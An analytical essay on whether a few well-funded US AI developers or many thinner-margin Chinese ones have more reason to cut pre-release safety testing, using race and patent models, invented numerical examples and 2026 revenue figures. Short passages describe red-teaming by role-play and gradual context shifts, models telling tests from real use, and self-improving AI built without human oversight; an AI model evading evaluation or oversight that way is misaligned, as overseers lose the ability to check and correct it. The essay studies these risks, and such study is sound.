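# Market structure and the incentive of AI developers to cut safety testing: oligopoly compared with fragmented, subsidised firms

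## The question, the terms and the two markets compared

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before selling them, and each company mostly decides for itself how long to test. While one company is testing, a rival can get ahead. AI policy researchers have worried since at least the 2010s that competition will push developers to test less than they themselves would like. It is less clear whether this pressure is stronger in some kinds of market than in others.

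In a simplified picture of the two largest AI industries, a handful of very large companies in the United States compete for what investors expect to be enormous profits, while in China more firms compete on thin margins with some help from the state. This contrast raises the question of which arrangement gives a frontier developer more reason to cut its testing short. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

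### What testing consists of, and what waiting costs

Safety testing here means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and fixing the problems found, before release or before wide use inside the company. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how evaluators prompt the model for harmful instructions or abusive content and record whether it refuses, offers something safer or helps. In red-teaming, specialists try to get round the model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. OpenAI adds reviews by outside experts. Testing with single prompts has become less informative, because current models carry out long tasks with tools and their safeguards may fail only after a user gradually shifts the context. The companies that sell the models do most of this work internally.

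The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that no set of tests can anticipate every later failure. Testing therefore has no natural end. A developer stops when another week of testing no longer seems worth what it would lose by waiting, and competition affects the size of that loss.

Developers publish their methods more readily than their calendars, and a typical duration is hard to give. A few cases from 2026 convey the scale:

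- OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, and launched it publicly on 9 July, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, recount.
- OpenAI later postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its own safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).
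- Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the costliest stage of building one, until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported. This delay comes before training, so it is a neighbour of pre-release testing and not an instance of it.

Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

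A delay of a few weeks matters because a model earns most of its revenue in a short period. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which draws on the company's IPO prospectus. Four weeks are about 15 percent of a six-month sales period. The developer can make up the lost income by selling the model for longer, but not if the next generation arrives on schedule and replaces it. Developers also release models close together. Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic released first, and a four-week delay would have made it last.

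Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors without similar constraints, and that new models might come too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public routinely disclose every risk their lawyers can identify, so these admissions are weak evidence about what Anthropic actually does. Employees at frontier developers nevertheless told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, while an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

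Bengio and colleagues state that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Governments may face a similar choice, since a country that expects others to go without safety measures has less reason to impose its own. Several developers have voluntarily adopted common measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term. These points concern competition in general and do not settle whether the problem is worse with few rivals or many.

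*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, is an early and careful statement of the problem. It starts with the ordinary reasons companies make safe products: customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators set minimum standards. A company certain of being first would test as much as those pressures made worthwhile. But if it has rivals, and each place in the race is worth more than the one below, it can improve its expected rank by moving effort from safety to speed. That worsens its rivals' expected ranks, which gives them a reason to do the same. If they all do, the ranking ends up roughly where it would have been anyway and every system is riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem, because all the companies would gain from restraint but each expects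 to gain by abandoning it.

Drug companies also hurry to market without a race to the bottom on safety, and Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers already penalise those companies for their failures. They acknowledged a weak point in their argument, which assumes a real advantage to going first. In many industries late entrants do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit. To examine the worst case, they also assumed that companies are driven by profit alone, though they did not believe this.

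### Four more weeks: an invented example

In an invented example, a firm has a finished model and can test it for four more weeks. Each week of delay costs the firm $50 million in profit from lost sales, or $200 million in total. Releasing the model now carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that does $60 billion of damage. Four more weeks of testing and repair would lower that chance to 1 percent, so the expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) would fall from $1.2 billion to $600 million.

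If the firm bears all of that harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, waiting saves it $600 million and costs it $200 million, so it tests. If it bears only one tenth, waiting saves it $60 million at the same cost, so it releases now, even though the model and the danger are the same. The firm breaks even when it bears one third of the harm. The nine tenths that it leaves out of its calculation in the second case are a hazard externality, which is the part of the risk created by one developer's speed that falls on others.

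Now suppose the firm is also competing for a prize of $10 billion, the extra profit a developer earns by leading rather than being one of several equals. If a four-week delay lowers the firm's chance of winning by five percentage points, the cost of waiting rises by $500 million to $700 million, and even the firm that bears all the harm releases early. If the delay lowered its chance by only one point, the total would be $300 million and that firm would still test. Contest sensitivity is how strongly a developer's chance of winning the prize depends on releasing earlier than its rivals.

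A common rule, meaning a speed limit or testing minimum that binds every developer, would remove the $500 million, because nobody's chance of winning changes if everyone waits four weeks. The firm that bears all the harm then tests willingly. The firm that bears a tenth of it still loses by waiting, unless many of its lost sales come back once its rivals wait too, so the rule needs some enforcement for that firm. Developers can also try to bind themselves through a pacing agreement, which limits how fast they advance capabilities so that safety work can keep up. This has the same problem with any member that bears little of the harm.

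### Three properties inside "market structure"

Market structure is the number and relative size of the firms in a market, how easily new firms can enter, and how revenue is divided among them. In an oligopoly, a few firms hold most of the sales and each reacts to the others. A fragmented market has many firms, none with a dominant share. The usual contrast between America and China conflates three properties that can vary separately: the number of rivals, the inequality of their rewards, and the source of their funds.

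The size of the prize depends on how unequal the rewards are, not on the number of firms. Two firms may split a market evenly and have little to win from each other, while fifty start-ups compete for a patent that only one of them can hold. Funding is also separate from the number of firms, since a government can support a monopolist as easily as a hundred small companies. A firm that can rely on such support has a soft budget constraint, meaning that it expects the state to cover its losses, which weakens the threat of failure.

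### Two opposed arguments

What may be called the prize argument finds the danger in the American market.

1. A few American developers compete for a very large prize, while Chinese developers compete for smaller ones. (fact)
2. Chinese developers can rely on the state for part of their costs, and American developers cannot. (fact)
3. The larger the prize, and the higher the contest sensitivity, the more a developer expects to lose with each week of testing. (theory)
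4. A developer that can survive arriving late is under less pressure to release early. (theory)
5. Therefore American developers will cut their testing, and Chinese developers need not. (conclusion)

The crowding argument reaches the opposite result.

1. China has more developers near the frontier than the United States. (fact)
2. The more rivals a developer has, the likelier it is that one of them will release while it is still testing. (theory)
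3. The more developers there are, the less one firm's caution lowers the total risk, and the smaller the share of any harm that falls on that firm. (theory)
4. A developer tests less when waiting costs it more or protects it less. (theory)
5. Therefore developers in the fragmented Chinese market will cut their testing more. (conclusion)

Anyone can in principle check the factual premises against company accounts and release records, but the size of the prize is partly a forecast. In a 2026 opinion article, the business and law professors Yang and Zhang leave open whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work) will bring outsize rewards to whoever builds it first, or whether the value will spread through cheap deployment across industry. If the value spreads, the prize is smaller in both countries.

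The theoretical premises hold only under certain conditions. A large prize makes developers hurry if the first to release wins it, but much less if a better product released a month later can win it. More rivals raise the chance that someone releases first, but they may also divide the profits and give each firm less reason to hurry. A firm that can survive a late release may still have reason to avoid one, so premise 4 of the prize argument is weaker than it looks. Askell and colleagues add that in a race with no finish line, a leader who is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so testing could be careful in a very unequal market for as long as the gap lasts.

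The two arguments are mostly compatible in theory, since a bigger prize and more competitors could both reduce testing. Their conclusions conflict because each varies one property and leaves out the others. Only evidence on the size of each effect could decide between them.

### The two markets in late 2026

Neither market fits its label exactly. The American one is an oligopoly led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none of them has stayed ahead for long, and Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, also develop advanced systems. Private money pays for most of the work. Google and Meta can draw on large advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the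 listing itself, on 19 November, raised another $81.3 billion. Some of the rivals also have financial ties to one another, which the textbook model of oligopoly leaves out. Google owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it and resells its models, so it gains something when Anthropic succeeds. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

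The Chinese market has more developers of similar capability, somewhat behind the American leaders; Amodei puts the gap at six to twelve months. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance all train large general-purpose models. Many Chinese companies release open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run a model's trained parameters, though Alibaba did not release the weights of its November flagship. Public support includes compute vouchers, common in Chinese cities, which pay part of a firm's bill for computing time. But Yang and Zhang describe the leading firms as privately owned, with limited state involvement, in a market whose rules and infrastructure the state arranges, so "subsidised" is a misleading word for the industry as a whole.

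DeepSeek fits the label particularly badly. Powerful state-backed institutions joined its funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, but so did many of China's private technology investors. An October report in Khaleej Times, *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026), names Tencent, a competitor, and the battery maker CATL among the largest backers. In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept control of the company and repeatedly told investors that he is pursuing AGI. If he means it, DeepSeek is competing for much the same prize as OpenAI, whatever the margins in its home market.

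## How much more the leading developer earns than its rivals

The prize argument holds only if a developer gains a great deal by finishing ahead of its rivals. Its supporters often predict that AI will have "power-law" winners, a phrase borrowed from venture capital. Revenue figures can test this prediction for today's market, but they are much weaker evidence about a future in which the first very capable system gives its owner a lasting lead.

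### Power laws, concentration and winner-take-all

Under a power law, if the leader earns R, the developer ranked r earns R divided by r^β, where β (beta) measures how steeply revenue falls with rank. If β is 0, every developer earns the same. If β is 1, the runner-up earns half as much as the leader and the next firm earns a third. If β is 2, they earn a quarter and a ninth.

A market can be highly concentrated even when its firms all earn the same amount. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Three firms with a third of the market each score about 3,333. Five firms whose shares follow a power law with β at 1 score lower, at about 2,800, even though the leader earns twice as much as the runner-up. In the extreme case, winner-take-all, the runner-up gets almost nothing even if its product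 was nearly as good or came out only a week later.

A developer deciding whether to test for another month cares about how much less it would earn in second place than in first. Revenue figures from a handful of firms cannot show whether earnings follow a power law, since some value of the exponent β will fit any two figures exactly. In this debate, "power law" usually means only a steep drop in revenue.

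### Forces that widen the gap

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, set out the cost argument for a steep drop in earnings from the leading developer to its rivals, writing when OpenAI's GPT-4 led the market. Training a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses) has a large one-time cost, but each additional answer costs little. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $100 million or more to train. The average cost of an answer falls as sales grow, because the training cost is spread over more answers.

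Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion on training and 0.2 cents on generating each answer. The average cost per answer is 0.3 cents for the firm that sells a trillion answers and 1.2 cents for the firm that sells 100 billion. At a price of half a cent per answer, the larger firm makes money and the smaller one cannot recover what it spent on training.

The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one developer can serve many industries for less than several specialists could. Vipra and Korinek expected computing power to become a serious barrier to newcomers, because better models needed ever larger training runs. They gave less weight to user data, which can improve a model and so attract more users. They forecast that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several), with intense competition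 among slightly less capable models.

They were more cautious about the value of being first, because an early leader would have to spend heavily on products, marketing and distribution to keep its advantage. But capability had advanced in jumps, which they thought gave established firms a strong incentive to make each jump themselves and bring it to market quickly. That incentive discourages long testing. They also thought concentration could benefit safety, since a dominant producer under less competitive pressure might take more account of the risks.

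The market at first moved away from monopoly. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an article about a follow-up paper by the same two economists. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92 percent, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. But training costs kept rising, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The follow-up paper also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one faster than its rivals can.

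Such a loop could make rewards much less equal even if rivals never fell further behind in time. Suppose a rival always stays three months behind the leader. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's model is about 19 percent more capable than the rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's model eight times as capable. However, rivals would have similar tools and could also catch up by copying.

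Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is only one input to research, so the figure does not show that models improve eight times as fast. Anthropic also wrote that AI could not yet design its own successor and might never do so.

### Forces that narrow it

In some uses, customers can easily switch models. The favourite model among users of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, changed nearly every month in 2025, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Programmers who use such a tool are unusually free to switch. In other uses, people grow used to one system, and INET lists that inertia among the forces that could help a leading developer.

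Anthropic's contracts leave it exposed to customers switching to rivals. Most customers pay for what they use, and the five largest supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The company warned investors that some large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

Open-weight models limit what the leading developer can charge for routine tasks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes companies that use frontier models only for the most complex tasks and cheap open-weight models for routine ones. Pinterest told investors that it had cut the cost of certain operations by more than 92 percent by using open models trained on its own data, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה*. The leader's premium then depends on tasks that open models cannot yet do.

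How long that premium lasts depends on the lag, and estimates of the lag differ widely. In 2026, Graylin put the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Amodei put it at six to twelve months. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Graylin argues against treating AI as a race and Amodei sells one of the leading products. Both estimates compare countries, but most Chinese models have open weights, so the estimates are also a rough guide to the open-weight lag.

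The disagreement over the lag matters for how much the leader earns, because Anthropic makes most of its revenue from a model in the first six months after release. With a lag of two or three months, a cheap substitute arrives during the leader's best sales period, while with a lag of nine months it arrives after the leader has earned most of the revenue.

The lag also varies by task. Zhipu claimed its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of reviewing code and finding vulnerabilities, but conceded that it trailed on harder tests of exploiting them, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

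Rivals catch up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek cited research in which small models trained this way imitated larger ones on general questions but lacked their breadth. Graylin says most or all developers now distil one another's models. Rhodium Group considers distillation only a partial remedy for Chinese developers' shortage of computing power.

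Prices have also kept falling. OpenAI won back business in 2026 partly through aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Graylin estimates that Chinese developers, who also compete on price at home, were charging about a tenth of American prices in early 2026.

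### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI was the clear market leader in mid-2023. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $3.5 billion, an estimate based on reports that its sales nearly tripled over the next year.

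By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion. The leader's revenue was now 1.7 times the runner-up's, down from about 2.5 times when OpenAI led. iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full amount of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share for some products. The gap in 2026 was therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

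OpenAI's early lead did not protect it for long, but Anthropic's rise shows how much a developer can gain in a year by selling a product that customers prefer. The evidence suggests that leading the market brings large gains, but that a rival can take the lead.

News reports often give run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a year. This can mislead when sales change quickly, and OpenAI's figures for autumn 2026 conflict. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* at the end of September that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI told investors that month that it was about $50 billion, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gave roughly the same figure at the end of November. Third-quarter revenue scaled to a year is $40 billion. Sales were growing during that quarter, so the run rate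 at its end was probably somewhat higher, which makes $50 billion more plausible than $70 billion.

*오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reported that the November figure was about 20 percent below OpenAI's own forecast. The shortfall was roughly $1 billion a month. The report attributes it to a weak launch of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only on 17 November, so the launch cannot explain most of two flat months. OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra may also have reduced its sales, though the timing alone does not establish this.

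Chinese developers earn far less. The table gives figures for two that publish accounts, Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu's figures come from Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). MiniMax's first-half figure comes from MiniMax (2026), and its run rate comes from Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026).

| Developer | Revenue in the first half of 2026 | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
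| Anthropic | $16.29 billion | over $65 billion (end of July) |
| OpenAI | about $7 billion in the second quarter alone | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Zhipu | 954 million yuan (about $140 million) | $1.6 billion (August) |
| MiniMax | $116.6 million | $800 million (August) |

Anthropic earned more than a hundred times as much as Zhipu in the first half of the year. By August its run rate was about 40 times Zhipu's, because Zhipu was earning nearly as much in a month as it had in the whole first half. Zhipu earned about a fifth more than MiniMax in the first half, and by August its run rate was twice MiniMax's. These figures exclude Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so they are not enough to establish how unequal rewards are among Chinese developers.

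Revenue also understates how widely people use Chinese models, because a popular model sold at a tenth of the price brings in little money. According to Graylin, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many developers' models, were Chinese.

The prize for leading depends on profit, however, and all four companies in the table reported losses. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million and OpenAI's was $10.9 billion. Part of that difference reflects how much each chose to spend on computing and development, so it does not measure what leading is worth. MiniMax's adjusted half-year loss was two and a half times its revenue, and Zhipu's loss was about twice its revenue.

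Leading has clearly made it easier to raise money. Anthropic's listing was a record, while OpenAI, which appeals to many of the same investors, cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and still struggled to reach it, ynet reports. A developer can spend this money on computing power for its next model, so a lead in sales may help produce a lead in capability.

### The prize that developers expect later

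Investors value both companies at many times their current annualised revenue. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Its value had fallen to about $1.5 trillion by the start of December, according to cash.ch's *Presse*. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, 25 times its run rate.

These valuations do not show whether investors expect a single winner. Two firms would each be worth half of a future market whether they were certain to split it equally or each had an even chance of taking all of it. High valuations may also rest on ordinary growth, since OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*.

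Anthropic's plans are better evidence of what it hopes to win. thezvi reads the prospectus as a business plan centred on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, with the company claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. This is a commentator's summary, and companies selling shares have reason to make their prospects look large. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic added in a later version of the filing that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, though it has not found that any current model exceeds it.

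A small chance of a very large future prize can matter more to a developer than the extra profit from leading today. Suppose leading is worth $2 billion in extra profit now, and a four-week delay lowers a developer's chance of leading by one percentage point. The delay then costs it $20 million in expected profit. If the developer also believes there is a 5 percent chance that the leader will gain a lasting advantage worth $1 trillion, the same delay costs a further $500 million. If it puts that chance at one in a thousand, the further cost is only $10 million.

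The decision to keep testing can therefore depend on a belief about a system that nobody has built, which current financial accounts do little to confirm or refute. Managers who doubt this belief may still act as though it were true, since they need money from investors who may hold it and face rivals who may be hurrying because of it.

### The case against a lasting lead

Graylin argues that the AI race has no finish line, because AI will keep developing after some system meets a given definition of AGI and competitors will reproduce what the first developer built. He compares this to America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years. Knowledge of software is also hard to contain. He cites reports that outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, and the accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. He adds that the loudest believers in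 a decisive lead are AI developers and their investors, who profit from public funding and lighter regulation.

Rhodium Group is sceptical of the idea in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage through chips, cloud computing and frontier models. It expects China to compete by spreading cheap models through industry and building the connected devices that run them. If much of the profit from AI comes from these industrial uses and devices, the company with the best model may not earn it.

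Past changes of leader are good evidence against a lasting lead under present conditions. They are weaker evidence against the feedback loop, because people still directed the research when those changes happened. The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than Graylin intends, because four years would be a very long monopoly in an industry where a model earns most of its revenue in six months.

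Those who expect the leader's advantage to last need to explain why rivals with similar chips and tools could not match its faster research. They also need to explain how a careful developer would stay ahead. Anthropic, for example, does not currently expect Claude to be able to design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and a rival willing to do without that oversight might overtake it.

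Zhipu, like DeepSeek, may expect much the same prize as its American rivals. Its founder, Tang Jie, reaffirmed the company's commitment to AGI in a July memo to employees, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese developers are short of computing power, which makes them less likely to reach AGI first and so lowers their expected gain. But a few weeks' delay costs Zhipu far less in current sales than it costs Anthropic, so if Zhipu does hurry, the hope of a lasting lead is probably a bigger part of its reason than of Anthropic's.

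## How the prize, shared risk and the number of rivals set the pace

A developer that hopes for a lasting lead still has to decide how much safety to give up for it, and the best choice depends on what its rivals do. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this choice. In all of them a bigger prize makes developers hurry, but the effect of adding another rival varies between models.

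### A race that the least careful team can win

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team that chooses 0.8 therefore lowers its score by 0.8 and, if it wins, has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

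*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs. A disaster leaves every team with 0, whoever caused it. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that sees a rival win safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds losing the race as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore has the same role as the prize, since it measures how much worse it is to come second than to win.

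Suppose first that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains des/μ. Against that, its own AI comes first 1/n of the time and is now riskier by d, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance at

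s = μ/(ne),

with any result above 1 counting as 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves safety, and so does doubling the enmity. Only the product of the two matters. Two teams at full enmity take the same risks as ten teams with enmity of 0.2, and bigger risks than five such teams.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the two most capable teams matter. When the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It prefers this riskier win to the leader's safer one whenever es is larger than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. An extra team raises the danger because the top two teams in a larger field are usually closer in capability.

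In the third case, where each team knows only its own capability, adding a rival can raise or lower the risk. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e(n − 1)), so it cuts safety when another rival enters. But the winner of a larger field is usually more capable, and more capable teams choose more safety. When μ is low, adding a third team to two makes disaster less likely if enmity is below one seventh. When μ is high, this can happen at greater enmity. For example, when μ is 3 and e is one half, a third team lowers the average risk from 8.3 to 7.4 percent.

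The formulas give these average chances of disaster when μ and e are both one half:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 84% | 80% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, unless they would choose full safety anyway. A team that knows it is behind knows it can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a close rival has to respond by cutting its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or every team's depends on μ. In the table, teams take the most risk when they know only their own, but with two teams and a μ of 3, the danger is about 16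 percent when they know both teams' capabilities and 8 percent when each knows only its own.

When μ is high, skill decides the race more than risk-taking does, and the race is safer in every version of the model. This is one of the model's more useful results for comparing markets, because it concerns neither the number of rivals nor the prize. If a month of testing rarely changes who leads, even bitter rivals can test with little risk of falling behind.

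The model leaves out the ordinary reasons for care that Askell and colleagues listed, such as lawsuits and cautious customers. It also treats the losing teams as harmless, although a developer in fourth place can release a dangerous AI system too.

### What patent races add

Teams in the Armstrong model give up only safety to go faster. Since the 1970s, economists had been studying races that cost money, mostly patent races, and had found that the effect of an extra rival can depend on how the firms pay.

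In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for research once, at the start, and a larger payment brings the invention sooner on average. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of getting the patent, so each firm pays less, although the industry still tends to finish earlier. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research every month until one of them wins. An extra rival then also shortens the time a firm expects to keep paying. This lowers the expected total cost of high monthly spending, so each firm spends more per month.

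AI developers pay in both ways, committing money to data centres years ahead, as Loury's firms do, and buying computing time and paying salaries as they go. The patent models therefore don't predict in general whether a developer with more rivals tries harder. In each of them, though, the race can be wasteful. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, examined how competition for a patent can push research beyond the pace that would be best for society, because a firm counts the whole patent as its gain even when it has beaten a rival by only a week.

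Nobody in these models gets hurt if the invention arrives too early. The newer models of AI add that danger.

### Scarce resources and the critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a limited budget of resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe but delays arrival. If N firms divide a fixed industry pool W equally, each faces the constraint

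speed + safety = W/N.

Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts part of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. In an invented example, a single firm with 100 units might devote 40 to speed and 60 to safety. Five firms with 20 units each might devote 12 to speed and 8 to safety, for totals of 60 and 40.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, competition makes AGI so dangerous that even the winner expects to lose, yet the firms continue to race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

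In an invented example, the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 300, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. The expected value of winning is 80 percent of 100 minus 20 percent of 300, which is 20. If more firms enter and each neglects safety, raising the risk to 30 percent, the expected value of winning falls to 70 minus 90, or minus 20. A firm that drops out while a rival wins at the same risk can expect minus 90, so racing is still 70 better than staying out, despite the expected loss.

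More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, firms put some of the money into safety and AGI becomes safer, while above it AGI becomes more dangerous. A government that gives each developer more computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a concentrated industry and increase it in a fragmented one. (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine a related question about the price of computing power.) Nobody knows where the critical number lies in the real industry, because it would depend on the size of the prize and the damage from a catastrophe, which are also unknown.

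Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that the government limit the number of competitors and then give the remaining ones enough support to work on both safety and capability. A publicly funded developer would help by being careful itself and by giving private firms less reason to hurry. A firm that could convincingly commit to caution would also lead its rivals to slow down.

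Bueno de Mesquita also concluded that AI developers may call for regulation simply because a rule that binds every company would relieve them of the pressure to keep up. The actions of some AI executives fit this explanation, but they also fit the less flattering one that large firms like rules that small firms find expensive.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow anyone down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even very large possible damage will not make firms careful if everyone shares it. If the cost of a catastrophe in the invented example above rises from 300 to 3,000, winning is worth minus 830 and watching a rival win is worth minus 900. The firm still races because the difference is still 70. The higher cost reduces both figures by the same amount.

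In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy AGI while its value changes unpredictably. Under ordinary investment theory, a firm in these conditions benefits from waiting because it learns more before committing its money. The fear of coming second removes most of that benefit. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region because it makes players expect a loss from more deployments without preventing any of them.

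Two remedies can close this gap. One is to make the player that deploys legally liable. That liability would no longer cancel out, and in the two-player model it has to reach the total damage to both players, or twice what each suffers. The other is to share the prize between winner and loser, which makes second place more bearable. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers beforehand, because they cannot tell whether a flaw will cause a small disaster or extinction. He expects smaller disasters, or "warning shots", to have little effect on their own because they leave the prize unchanged.

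The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the firm holds back. If holding back makes the catastrophe less likely, greater potential damage deters the firm more. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players choose before the race begins, and restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also assumes that the second player gets almost nothing, which does not describe today's market, where Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

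### The hurdle for one more month

The models so far show which way each force pushes, but not how strongly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a new preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers on each force. Its inputs are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's behaviour. Gan disclosed using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft.

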